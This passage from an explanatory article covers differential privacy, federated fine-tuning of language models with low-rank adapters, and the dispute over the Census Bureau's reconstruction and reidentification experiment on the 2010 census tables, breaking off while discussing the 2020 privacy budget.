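# Differential Privacy in the 2020 US Census and in Federated Language Model Training

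## What are federated language models, and what does differential privacy promise?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results computed from confidential data. A computation meets it if changing one unit of the data, such as one person's record, changes the probabilities of the possible outputs by only a bounded amount. Data holders usually meet the standard by adding random noise of a known size to what they publish, and they track the privacy loss from each publication. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the idea in 2006, and it has since spread to official statistics and machine learning.

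A statistics office that publishes tables and a group of hospitals that train a language model together both hold records they may not disclose, and both release numbers computed from those records, such as table cells or model weights. Even numbers computed from many people's records can reveal individuals. The US Census Bureau showed that an outsider could rebuild individual records from its 2010 tables, and it protected the 2020 census with differential privacy, which adds noise to the published statistics. The method is now a precedent and no longer current policy, because the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned added noise from Census Bureau statistics in June 2026. Training a model together carries a similar risk, since researchers have shown that an attacker can sometimes compute a participant's training text from the numbers it sent.

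### A round of federated training

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, which can number in the billions. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on specialised text. In federated learning the participants, called clients, keep their data and send only changes to the model to a central server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its standard algorithm. One round runs as follows:

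1. The server chooses the clients for the round and sends them the current model. With millions of phones it takes a random fraction; a small group of organisations would normally all take part.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data, a small batch at a time, for one or more passes. After each batch it shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the prediction error.
3. Each client returns its new weights, or the difference between them and the weights it received. That difference is the client's update.
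4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more data. If client k has n_k of the n training examples and returns the weights w_k, the new model is the sum of (n_k / n) · w_k over all clients in the round.

The server then sends out the new model and the next round begins. The local training in step 2 reduces communication, which McMahan and colleagues regarded as the main constraint. Their method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than one in which clients return a single gradient (the direction and size of the change computed from their data) each round.

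They also thought that it helped privacy. It is a theorem that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and they expected that for typical models it would contain much less. A footnote in the same paper gives an exception to this expectation. In a simple model with one input per vocabulary word, the non-zero entries of the gradient identify exactly which words a user typed.

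Phones were the first clients in federated training. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Google uses to train models for Gboard, the Android keyboard. It also mentions speech and keyboard models at Apple, hospitals that train on medical records and banks that train fraud detectors. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) distinguishes "cross-device" training, on up to millions of phones or wearables with little data each, from "cross-silo" training, in which two to a hundred organisations each take part for the whole run. The Gboard models are small, with at most 10 million parameters on Google's newest system. Federated training of large language models is cross-silo. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that three US nuclear security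 laboratories (Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos) now run federated training in production, some of it on classified machines and on their own proprietary data. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) reports trials with Meta's Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters over eight rounds, with a 70-billion-parameter federated run still in progress. In a separate project, four Energy Department supercomputers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry tasks. Its error on test data fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight rounds, and it outperformed every model trained at a single site.

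The nuclear laboratories exchange complete sets of weights under a memorandum of understanding, which made the exchange possible, according to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*. Keeping the files at each laboratory does not ensure that the model will not memorise or replicate their data, and the article lists this as future work.

### Low-rank adapters

Sending a complete model back and forth uses a lot of bandwidth. One copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 130 gigabytes, and Kotevska and colleagues expect full exchange to become impractical at a trillion parameters. The usual remedy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft to reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning at a single site (*LoRA*, 2021).

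Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Take one such matrix W, with m rows and n columns. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W becomes W + BA, where B is m-by-r and A is r-by-n.

Whoever sets up the training chooses the rank, r. Only A and B change in training, so the number of trainable values falls from m · n to r(m + n). For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 reduces the number from 16.8 million to 131,072, a factor of 128. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Higher ranks are common in federated work. In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), the winning entries on a public leaderboard for federated fine-tuning use ranks of 16 to 32.

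Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. In practice, a fixed constant also scales the product. Because the gradient for A contains B as a factor, the first step changes only B.

In federated fine-tuning, the clients then exchange only A and B. In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation*, Abourayya, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026) calculate the upload size for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with rank 32 on two matrices per layer. One upload is about 504 mebibytes, compared with about 810 gigabytes for the full model at the same precision. They consider even this too much, and propose that clients exchange the models' answers to public prompts instead of any weights.

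Averaging low-rank matrices causes a complication that averaging whole weights does not. If the server averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, the product of the two averages differs from the average of the products. With two clients, the correct average is (B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) / 2, but the server gets (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) / 4, which includes the terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ that no client trained. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats these cross terms as a source of error that grows when the clients' data differ.

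Adapters have done well in experiments. Sherpa.ai, a company that sells a federated learning platform, tested them on public medical and financial datasets in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), and federated fine-tuning performed nearly as well as training on pooled data. *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), a study approved by Yale's ethics board, also uses adapters to fine-tune medical models across institutions. Neither study tested a live service. Formal privacy protection is even less mature. Kotevska and colleagues write that researchers have shown the newer methods for reducing the accuracy loss from differential privacy only in controlled settings, not on the largest deployed systems.

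Even a small update can reveal a client's text. A client training an adapter still sends over a hundred thousand numbers per matrix, all computed from its text, which is enough to encode the text itself.

### The definition

Let D be a confidential dataset and D′ a neighbouring dataset, meaning one that differs from D in a single unit, for instance one person's record. Let M be a randomised computation, which can give different outputs on the same data because it includes noise. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

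Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality has to hold in both directions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than about 10.5 per cent more likely with a given person's record than without it. With ε = 5, a result can be up to about 148 times as likely, a limit that on its own rules out little. δ is a small allowance for rare outputs that exceed the limit, and data holders commonly set it at one in a million or lower.

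An exact count fails this test for every ε. If 412 patients have a diagnosis, the output "412" has probability one. If one of those patients is removed, that probability falls to zero, and no multiple of zero reaches one. So a data holder that wants the guarantee has to randomise. The probabilities in the formula come only from the randomness in M, so the inequality holds without any assumption about how the data arose or what an attacker already knows.

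*Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) uses another reading of ε, as a limit on an attacker's success. Suppose an attacker sees the output and must decide whether it came from D or D′. If the attacker accepts a false alarm rate of α, the chance of a correct detection is at most e^ε · α + δ.

### Noise, sensitivity and rho

The amount of noise a release needs depends on how much one unit can change the answer. The sensitivity, written Δ, is the largest such change between any two neighbouring datasets. The most common way to add noise, the Gaussian mechanism, draws it from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

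With normal noise, the ratio between an output's probabilities under D and D′ grows without limit in the tails, so the Gaussian mechanism satisfies the definition only with a δ above zero, and then for a whole family of pairs (ε, δ). *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) proposed a form of the guarantee that suits normal noise better. It uses the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities under D and D′, and is random because the output is random. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, requires this loss to be small and tightly concentrated. Formally, the Rényi divergence of order α between the two output distributions, a measure of how different they are, must be at most ρα for every α above 1. Roughly, the privacy loss then behaves no worse than a normal variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ.

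For the Gaussian mechanism the parameter has a short formula:

ρ = Δ² / (2σ²).

When several releases draw on the same data, their privacy losses accumulate by a rule called composition, under which the ρ values add up. Adding ε values is also valid, but it overstates the loss when there are many releases. The total ρ that a data holder allows over all its releases is its privacy budget. Terada and colleagues note that the Census Bureau adopted zCDP for the 2020 census.

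To report an ε, the holder converts. Bun and Steinke show that the chance of a privacy loss above ρ + λ is at most e^(−λ²/4ρ). Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for λ gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

For the hospital with 412 patients, adding or removing one patient changes the count by one, so Δ = 1. The hospital adds noise with σ = 10 and publishes, say, 405. This gives ρ = 1/200 = 0.005, which converts to ε ≈ 0.53 when δ is one in a million. An attacker with a 5 per cent false alarm rate can detect a particular patient's presence at most 8.5 per cent of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

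Suppose the hospital answers the same question again with fresh noise and publishes 423. The total ρ is now 0.01, and ε rises to about 0.75, not to the 1.06 that doubling would give. A reader can average the two figures, and the noise in the average has a standard deviation of about 7.1. A single release with that much noise would also have ρ = 0.01, so adding the ρ values accounts exactly for what the reader learns by averaging. After a hundred releases, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 1, which nearly reveals the true count, and the total ρ is 0.5 and ε is about 5.8.

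Printing the figure 405 a second time causes no further privacy loss. Rounding it, copying it or using it in another calculation is post-processing, and Bun and Steinke prove that no later computation on a protected output can weaken the guarantee. Post-processing can still distort the numbers. Suppose the true count is 3 and the hospital replaces negative results with zero because a negative number of patients makes no sense. The published value then averages about 5.7, nearly twice the true count.

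A patient can change a count by at most one, but nothing limits how far an unusual document can push a model's weights. Whoever adds the noise to a model update therefore clips each contribution first, scaling any that is longer than a fixed length C down to C. Removing one contributor then changes the sum of contributions by at most C. The noise multiplier z is σ/C, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and each round has a privacy loss of ρ = 1/(2z²). These losses add up because each round is a new release from the same data, so a client that takes part in all eight rounds of a run with z = 1 has a total loss of ρ = 4.

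### The unit of privacy

The guarantee can protect one record, one person, one device or one institution, and the same ε means something different in each case. Wen and colleagues define neighbours as datasets that differ in one data point, which gives record-level protection. Google's system protects everything a device contributed. Kotevska and colleagues note that in scientific collaborations the unit that needs protection is often an institution.

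Bun and Steinke show that a guarantee of ρ for one record becomes k²ρ for a group of k records. Suppose the hospital had counted clinical notes instead of patients, with the same noise and the same ρ of 0.005 per note. For a patient with 20 notes, ρ would be 400 times as high, or 2, which converts to an ε of about 12.5. The hospital could truthfully advertise an ε of 0.53 per note even though that patient would have almost no formal protection.

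Protecting a larger unit reduces accuracy, especially when there are few clients. With a noise multiplier of 1, averaging over 6,500 phones, the number in each of Google's rounds, leaves noise of about 1/6,500 of the clipping length in each coordinate of the update. The clipping length is the maximum length of one client's entire update. Averaging over three laboratories leaves noise of about a third of that length in each coordinate. This seems to be the main reason a small consortium would favor record-level protection, even when the institutions' own secrets are at stake.

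### Who adds the noise

The guarantee also depends on who sees the numbers before the noise goes in.

If each client adds its own noise, it doesn't need to trust anyone else. In the method of Wen and colleagues, each client clips its gradients and adds noise during its own training, so its update is already protected when it is sent. The drawback is more total noise, because no client can rely on the noise the others add. If each of K clients adds enough to protect its own update, the noise in the sum is √K times as large as one client's noise, or ten times as large for a hundred clients.

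A trusted server can add noise once, to the sum of the clients' updates. This is the most accurate arrangement, and it resembles that of the Census Bureau, which held the raw census records and added noise before publication. The privacy guarantee applies to what outsiders see, but the server sees every client's exact update, which rival banks may be unwilling to accept.

Secure aggregation can avoid both drawbacks. It is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. In a common construction, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each upload looks random, but the secrets cancel in the total. In Google's earlier system, which used such a protocol, each client also added a share of the noise, and the shares together made up one dose.

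Secure aggregation without noise gives no differential privacy, because it reveals the exact sum of the clients' updates. In a group of three, two clients can subtract their own updates from the sum to get the third's. Having each client add part of the noise only partly prevents this, since the same two clients can also subtract the noise they added.

Google has since moved to a design in which phones upload their training data in encrypted form. Only programs listed in a public log can decrypt it, and they do so inside server hardware that shields its memory from the operator. The noise is also added inside this hardware. Outsiders can inspect the program and check the guarantee, which they could not do under the old system because the server's work was hidden from them. However, the training data now leaves the phone, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this type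 has known weaknesses.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy limits what others can learn because a person took part, but not what they can learn about that person from everyone else's data. Suppose a model fine-tuned on hospital records learns that patients on a certain drug often develop liver trouble. An insurer that knows a man takes the drug can then guess that he may have liver trouble, whether or not his records were in the training data. Because the model would have learned almost the same thing without his records, this inference doesn't violate differential privacy, though he may still feel that it violates his privacy.

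This is deliberate, since a release that taught nothing about the population would be useless. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues, includes useful information about the population in what a privacy-preserving analysis should deliver. NIST, the US standards agency, published the final guidelines in March 2025 to help organisations think about vendors' claims, such as the claim that reidentification (attaching a named person to a record) becomes impossible. The mathematics does not support that claim, only a bound whose strength depends on ε, δ and the unit.

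The difference between protecting a record and protecting an institution matters most when organisations train a model together. Under a record-level guarantee, any fact that appears in thousands of a client's documents counts as a pattern in the population. Examples include a hospital's high infection rate and a company's code name for an unannounced product. The model may learn such facts and repeat them to the other organisations without breaching the guarantee.

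## How were individual records rebuilt from the 2010 census tables?

The hospital in the earlier example revealed more each time it answered the same question. Answers to different questions about the same people also add up, because each one rules out some of the datasets that could have produced the others. In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, published three years before the definition of differential privacy, Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved that enough sufficiently accurate answers allow almost all of a dataset to be reconstructed.

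"Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy" models a confidential database as a string of n zeros and ones, one digit per person. A one might mean that the person has a certain diagnosis. An outsider can name any group of people and ask how many ones it contains, and the data holder answers with an error of at most E. If the holder answers for every possible group, the outsider can search for a string that fits all the answers to within E. Any such string is wrong about at most 4E people.

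Let m be the number of people whose true digit is one but who have a zero in the outsider's string. The holder has answered a question about exactly this group. The true count is m, the count in the outsider's string is 0, and the answer is within E of both, so m is at most 2E. By the same argument, at most 2E people have a true digit of zero but a one in the outsider's string. With 1,000 people and answers off by up to 10, the outsider gets at least 960 people right. If the answers are exact, the outsider gets everyone right.

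Nobody can ask about all 2^1000 possible groups within a population of 1,000. Dinur and Nissim's main result is that a fast algorithm needs only a modest number of questions to reconstruct the data, unless the errors are about as large as the square root of n, which is about 32 for 1,000 people. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes a textbook summary of the result: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

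Each cell of a census table is the answer to a question of this kind, such as how many boys under five live on a block. But the statistics office chooses the questions, so we can't tell from the theorem alone whether the published tables contain enough information to rebuild individual records.

### Subtracting one table from another

A small invented block shows how tables can turn into records. Five people live there, and the statistics office publishes these counts:

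| | Women 30–34 | Men 30–34 | Women 70–74 | Boys 5–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White residents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| White residents who are not Hispanic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

It also publishes two sets of totals for the block: four White residents and one Asian resident, and one Hispanic resident. (The census treats Hispanic origin, which it calls ethnicity, as separate from race.)

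Subtracting the second row from the first leaves one woman in her early thirties who isn't White, and the totals make her Asian. Subtracting the third row from the second leaves the boy, who must be White and Hispanic. He is the block's only Hispanic resident, so the Asian woman is not Hispanic. The reader now has five complete records:

- a woman aged 30–34, White, not Hispanic
- a woman aged 30–34, Asian, not Hispanic
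- a man aged 30–34, White, not Hispanic
- a woman aged 70–74, White, not Hispanic
- a boy aged 5–9, White, Hispanic

No other list of five people fits the tables.

*Escalation of Commitment* (Muralidhar and Ruggles 2024) applies the same arithmetic to a real Manhattan block with 474 residents, 50 of them women aged 22 to 24. Forty-four of these women are White, and 43 are White and not Hispanic, which leaves one Hispanic White woman. Five are Asian, and the block has no Hispanic Asian residents. The tables list two Hispanic women in the age group, so the second must be the one woman whose race is recorded as "other". By Muralidhar and Ruggles's count, simple table lookups and subtractions rebuild the records of everyone in 88 per cent of inhabited blocks.

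Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Steven Ruggles, two of the Census Bureau's strongest critics, offered the example to rebut its claim that only recent advances in computing had made reconstruction possible. They think the Bureau must have known about it when it published the tables. But their example also means that both sides agree that the tables reveal the sex, age group, race and ethnicity of most residents. They mainly dispute whether this lets anyone learn something about a named person.

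### The Bureau's experiment

The Bureau went further by trying to rebuild records for the whole country and prove where they were correct. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) describes the attempt in full. Abowd, Adams and their colleagues all worked for the Bureau or its contractors during the research, and John Abowd was the Bureau's chief scientist.

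The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, in 180 sets of tables, about a population of 308.7 million. The team used 34 of the sets. They contain about 5 billion statistics that don't simply follow from one another, or roughly 16 for each resident. The team aimed to rebuild five facts about each person: census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. A block is the smallest area in the census, often a few dozen people, and blocks make up larger areas called tracts, which typically have a few thousand residents. The calculation ran roughly as follows:

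1. For each tract, list every possible combination of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The unknown is how many people have each combination.
2. Write each cell of the published tables as an equation. The count of Asian women aged 22 to 24 on a block, for example, equals the sum of the unknowns for Asian women aged 22, 23 and 24, Hispanic or not.
3. Have a solver find values that satisfy every equation at once. The values must be whole numbers of zero or more, which makes this an integer programming problem. The requirement excludes many solutions that ordinary algebra would allow, such as half a person in each of two categories.
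4. Turn the values into rows. A value of 3 becomes three identical records.

The reconstruction is weakest for exact ages. The block tables use 38 age groups, with single years up to 21 and then bands such as 22–24 and 25–29. Only the tract tables give single years throughout, so the solver can often assign exact ages to blocks in many ways that fit the tables equally well.

A solution that fits the tables might still be wrong if others fit too. The team therefore ran a further optimisation to calculate an upper limit on how far any other solution could be from the first. Where that limit is zero, the solution is unique and must match the records the Bureau tabulated, since those records also fit the tables. An attacker can run this check using only the published tables.

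With ages in the 38 groups, the limit was zero in 70 per cent of blocks. These are mostly smaller blocks, home to 97 million people, or 31 per cent of the population. In the other blocks the tables leave some doubt, usually about which person in a given sex and age group has which race or ethnicity.

The attacker recovers swapped records, not people's original answers, and this limit of the proof became central to the dispute. Before making the tables, the Bureau protected the answers by swapping the locations of some households with those of others that had the same number of people and adults. It favoured households in small blocks and those with a member whose race was unique on the block. The team, which could see the original responses, found that the swapped records agreed with them in 96.4 per cent of cases with ages in groups, but in only 74 per cent on blocks with fewer than ten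 residents. The rebuilt records agreed with the original responses in 91.9 per cent of cases with ages in groups, but in only 46.6 per cent when exact age had to match.

The team also concludes that it makes little sense to hold tables and individual records to different standards if anyone can turn the tables into nearly complete records for single blocks. This conclusion doesn't depend on naming anyone. When the Bureau published individual records from 2010, it released only a 10 per cent sample, identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people, and required each category to include at least 10,000 people nationally. It set no such minimum for its main tables, because statisticians had long assumed that totals were safer than records. The team's argument seems right to us for any data holder that publishes both.

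### Attaching a name to a record

Reconstruction needs only published tables and produces records without names. To reidentify people, an attacker matches these records to an outside list of names, addresses, sexes and ages, such as a marketing database, and learns details about them that the list lacked.

Suppose the attacker's list for the invented block includes one boy between five and nine and two women in their early thirties. The boy fits only one record, so the attacker learns that he is Hispanic. Both women fit the same two records, one White and one Asian, so the attacker can only guess which is whose.

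The team matched the rebuilt records by block, sex and age to two lists that didn't include race or ethnicity. One was commercial data on 286.7 million people that the Bureau had bought around 2010. The other was an extract of 276 million people from the census itself, used to simulate an attacker with excellent information. The team then checked each inferred race and ethnicity against the real census response, which an outside attacker couldn't do.

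The results need a comparison with plain guessing. An attacker who knows only a block's racial and ethnic make-up could assign its most common group to everyone, or guess at random in proportion to each group's size. The table gives the share of matched people whose race and ethnicity each method got right. The last two columns cover a much smaller set of people at special risk.

| Method | Everyone, commercial list | Everyone, census extract | At special risk, commercial list | At special risk, census extract |
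|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Most common group on the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

For the population as a whole, the rebuilt records did about as well as guessing the most common group on each person's block, and they did worse with the commercial list. Many American blocks are so uniform that this guess is usually right.

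Abowd and colleagues argue that a correct guess of this sort does not breach confidentiality. Their test is whether the attacker could have drawn the same conclusion if the person had never answered the census. They give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7 per cent of residents identified as White alone in 2020. Anyone can guess that a resident there is White, whether or not she returned her form. Differential privacy makes the same distinction in the case of the man whose liver trouble an insurer can guess from other patients' records.

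People are at special risk if their race and ethnicity differ from the most common combination on their block, they are the block's only resident of their sex and age group, and the tables for their block have only one solution. As with the Hispanic boy, the attacker would have nothing to match if their own records were not in the data. The census extract contains 3.4 million such people, and the team reports that an attacker can infer their race and ethnicity with 95 per cent accuracy.

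The attacker could match 2.42 million of the 3.36 million people and was right about 2.30 million, which is 95 per cent of those matched but 68 per cent of the whole group. The unmatched 950,000 or so had no corresponding record on their block even in the swapped file, so swapping does seem to have hidden them. With the commercial list, the attacker correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of 560,000 people. The 2.30 million are less than 1 per cent of the population, but the legal duty of confidentiality covers every respondent.

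The risk extends beyond this group, though with less certainty. About 23.8 million people differ from the most common group on their block and live on blocks with fewer than 100 residents. Their rebuilt records were right more than half the time, at least 32 percentage points more often than random guesses made in proportion to each group's share of the block.

### An attack on a desktop computer

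Researchers outside the Bureau, including Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick et al., 2022). Their method starts with a random set of rows, adjusts them step by step until their statistics come close to the published ones, and rounds the result to valid categories.

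Because the method uses randomness, each run produces a somewhat different set of rows. The researchers repeat the run many times and rank the rows by how often they appear. If each run were a fair draw from all the datasets that fit the tables, rows that appeared more often would be more likely to be real. The researchers admit they can't show that the runs are fair draws, so they justify the ranking by its results.

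The researchers had no access to the confidential responses, so they tested the method on synthetic records that the Bureau had generated to resemble the 2010 census, using one tract and six blocks from each state. When they left out the block label in the tract test, more than 90 per cent of the rows in roughly the top half of the ranking matched synthetic records. The attack was more accurate than guesses based on national, state or county data. It was less accurate than a guess based on half of the same tract's residents, information that no attacker would normally have, but more accurate when it also started from that information. The experiments ran on an ordinary desktop computer with a gaming graphics card.

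In *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023) reran the experiment with the same code and counted how many residents shared each row. The highest-ranked rows were the most common ones, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.99. Someone whose record matches those of dozens of neighbours is hard to single out. Rare rows in the reconstructions were almost never real. The number of distinct rows that matched nobody was also 4 to 48 times the number of distinct rows in the data.

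Dick and colleagues replied in a later article that a record shared by several people can still reveal private information about them. If two men of the same age, race and education also match in every other respect, an attacker who learns the record they share learns both their incomes. The reasoning is sound, but the example was invented and concerned a different survey with far more questions than the census.

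The ranking looks weak as a way to find unusual people, perhaps partly because of the choice of test data. The team deliberately included each state's largest block, and about 10 per cent of the records on the test blocks were unique, compared with 57 per cent of people in the actual 2010 census when records include exact age. The criticism doesn't affect the Bureau's proof that only one solution exists, because that proof doesn't rely on repeated runs.

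### Chance and the number of solutions

The Bureau defended the 2020 method in court before it published the full experiment, and at first outsiders had only a few headline figures to examine. One was that 46.48 per cent of the rebuilt records matched someone on the same block by sex, exact age, race and ethnicity. To estimate how often a random record would match, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, simulated 10,000 blocks and filled them with people drawn from the national distribution of age and sex. A randomly chosen combination of age and sex was present on a block 52.6 per cent of the time. Assigning everyone a block's most common race and ethnicity is right in 77.8 per cent of cases, so guesswork would match on all four traits 40.9 per cent of the time, not far below the Bureau's figure.

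The Bureau replied that chance could not explain its results on blocks with fewer than ten people, where its match rate was just over 20 per cent and the simulation matched age and sex in only 2.6 per cent of cases. Ruggles and Van Riper answered that someone who knows a person's five-year age band and guesses the year will be right about one time in five. But this assumes that the tables reveal the age band, and Ruggles and Van Riper themselves write that the tables can be rearranged into individual records with nearly perfect accuracy.

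Their objection holds for the national figures, where Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that simple guessing does about as well as the attack. But chance can't explain the result for the people at special risk. For them, the attacker was right 95 per cent of the time, while the better of the two guessing methods was right only 21 per cent of the time.

Experiments with heavier swapping show that matches on age group depend on the real records. If most matches happened by chance, replacing half the records on a block should make little difference. In the 2025 paper, which grouped ages, agreement with the original responses was 91.1 per cent when 5 per cent of housing units were swapped and 62.6 per cent when half were. The critics cited an early trial by the Bureau in which heavier swapping lowered the match rate only from 44.6 to 42.7 per cent, but that trial required exact age to match.

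Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a rebuilt record proves nothing if many reconstructions fit the tables. He looked at 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 who lived on nine blocks of a tract in Laramie County, Wyoming. The tract tables show that one was 25, seven were 26, two were 27, two were 28 and one was 29. There are 13 ways to place the man aged 25, then 792 for the men aged 26, 10 for those aged 27 and 3 for those aged 28, which makes 308,880 solutions. He then built ten reconstructions for all 338 men aged 25 to 29 in the tract. Following the procedure that the Bureau had described in court, he matched each reconstruction to a simulated outside list, first by exact age and then, for the records left over, by age to within one year. On average, two reconstructions gave a record the same identity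 only 16 per cent of the time, and no record received the same identity in all ten.

The objection holds for exact ages, which explains why agreement fell to 46.6 per cent when exact age had to match. It does not hold for age groups, because all 308,880 solutions put the same number of Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29 on each block. Muralidhar challenged the Bureau to prove that its reconstruction was unique, and the 2025 paper does so for 70 per cent of blocks when ages are grouped. An attacker can match the only man in an age group on a block without knowing his exact age. The objection still partly applies to the 212 million people on the other blocks, since their tables allow more than one solution.

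### Circular confirmation

Muralidhar and Ruggles also object to how the Bureau confirmed its matches. A rebuilt record has no name, so it takes its personal identifier from the outside list. The Bureau counted a match as confirmed if the census had a person on that block with the same identifier, sex, age, race and ethnicity. If ten women aged 22 to 24 live on a block and all are White and not Hispanic, the attacker can attach their names to the ten records in any order, and the procedure will confirm all ten. In their view, these confirmations show only that the outside list had the right people on the block.

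They calculate that 17.4 per cent of people are the only person of their sex and age group on their block. The Bureau had claimed matches for 97 per cent, so they conclude that most of these were arbitrary pairings. Their criticism is consistent with the figures the Bureau gave in court in 2021, which put the number of exposed people at 52 million at least and possibly 179 million.

The procedure is less circular than the critics suggest, because the outside list did not contain race or ethnicity. The attacker has to get these from the rebuilt record, so comparing them with the real response is a fair test. The ten women still don't count as a breach, because the block's totals alone would have revealed the same thing. The 2025 paper addresses this by relying mainly on people who are unique by sex and age group, a restriction the critics had asked for. Its national totals are still open to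 the same criticism. The better-supported figure is the count of 2.3 million people whose race and ethnicity the attacker inferred correctly from the census extract, and even this assumes very good outside data.

The Bureau announced in September 2017 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues date the decision to 2018 and write that it rested entirely on the reconstruction results available then. The evidence about reidentification came later, which Muralidhar and Ruggles see as a sign that the Bureau was defending a choice it had already made. They may be right, but that doesn't change what the later experiments found.

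### Swapped records and real harm

Critics also point out that an attacker can rebuild the data only as it stood after swapping. Sánchez and colleagues add that the Bureau targeted its swapping at people who were unique on their block, so a unique record in the reconstruction may well belong to a household from elsewhere.

The 2025 paper tests this directly by comparing the attacker's conclusions with the original responses. Swapping protected about 950,000 of the people at special risk, whom the attacker couldn't match. Among those the attacker could match, only about 5 per cent of the inferences were wrong. Even in the trial that swapped half of all housing units, the attacker with the census extract was still right about 78 per cent of the matched people at special risk. Noise of the 2020 kind cut that figure to about 22 per cent. People at special risk couldn't tell from the published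 tables whether swapping had protected them.

Muralidhar and Ruggles write that nobody has documented a real reidentification from the published census tables. This remains true after the 2025 paper, which reports a simulation by the Bureau itself. Ruggles and Van Riper write that the census asks for little sensitive information and that much of what it asks for is available from voter rolls and property records, so they doubt that an attacker would go to the trouble.

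The Bureau's side replies that the law forbids any publication "whereby the data furnished by any particular establishment or individual" can be identified, without requiring proof of harm. It also argues that people who misuse data don't usually advertise it, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that no misuse has occurred. Commercial databases often lack information on children. Their errors limited the attack in 2010, but they were much more accurate by 2020. Dick and colleagues recall that the government used census data to find Japanese Americans for internment during the Second World War. This shows why people might fear disclosure, although the officials did not need to reconstruct anything.

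The strongest claims about harm depend on rebuilding households and the relationships within them, which the experiment did not do. Abowd and colleagues suggest that similar attacks could reveal same-sex couples, adopted children, older people living alone and tenants who exceed their lease's occupancy limit. They write that adding the necessary variables is straightforward. Muralidhar and Ruggles disagree because the block tables don't break relationship down by sex, age and race together. Many different sets of records would therefore probably fit the tables. The Bureau has not published a reconstruction that includes relationships, so neither side has shown that it is right.

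## How did the 2020 census add noise, and what did it cost in accuracy?

The Census Bureau announced in September 2017 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. Muralidhar and Ruggles point out that it released no details of its attack on the 2010 tables until 2021, after it had collected the new census. Until then, users of census data could not examine the Bureau's reasons and could judge only the accuracy of the protected numbers, and many complained.

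### A rising budget

In a 2018 rehearsal for the census, the U.S. Census Bureau set ε at 0.25 and kept the population of every county exact. It decided to attach a warning that the results might be too inaccurate for anything except testing the software (U.S. Census Bureau, 2019).

From October 2019 the Bureau ran successive versions of its method on 2010 census data and published the output so that users could compare it with the 2010 tables. The first demonstration dataset had an ε of 4 for the tables about people and 2 for the housing tables, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2010 Demonstration Data Products* (2019). The ε for people stayed at 4 in three more datasets in 2020. The California Department of Finance notes in *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* that users found significant distortions in the counts for small areas and for racial and ethnic groups.

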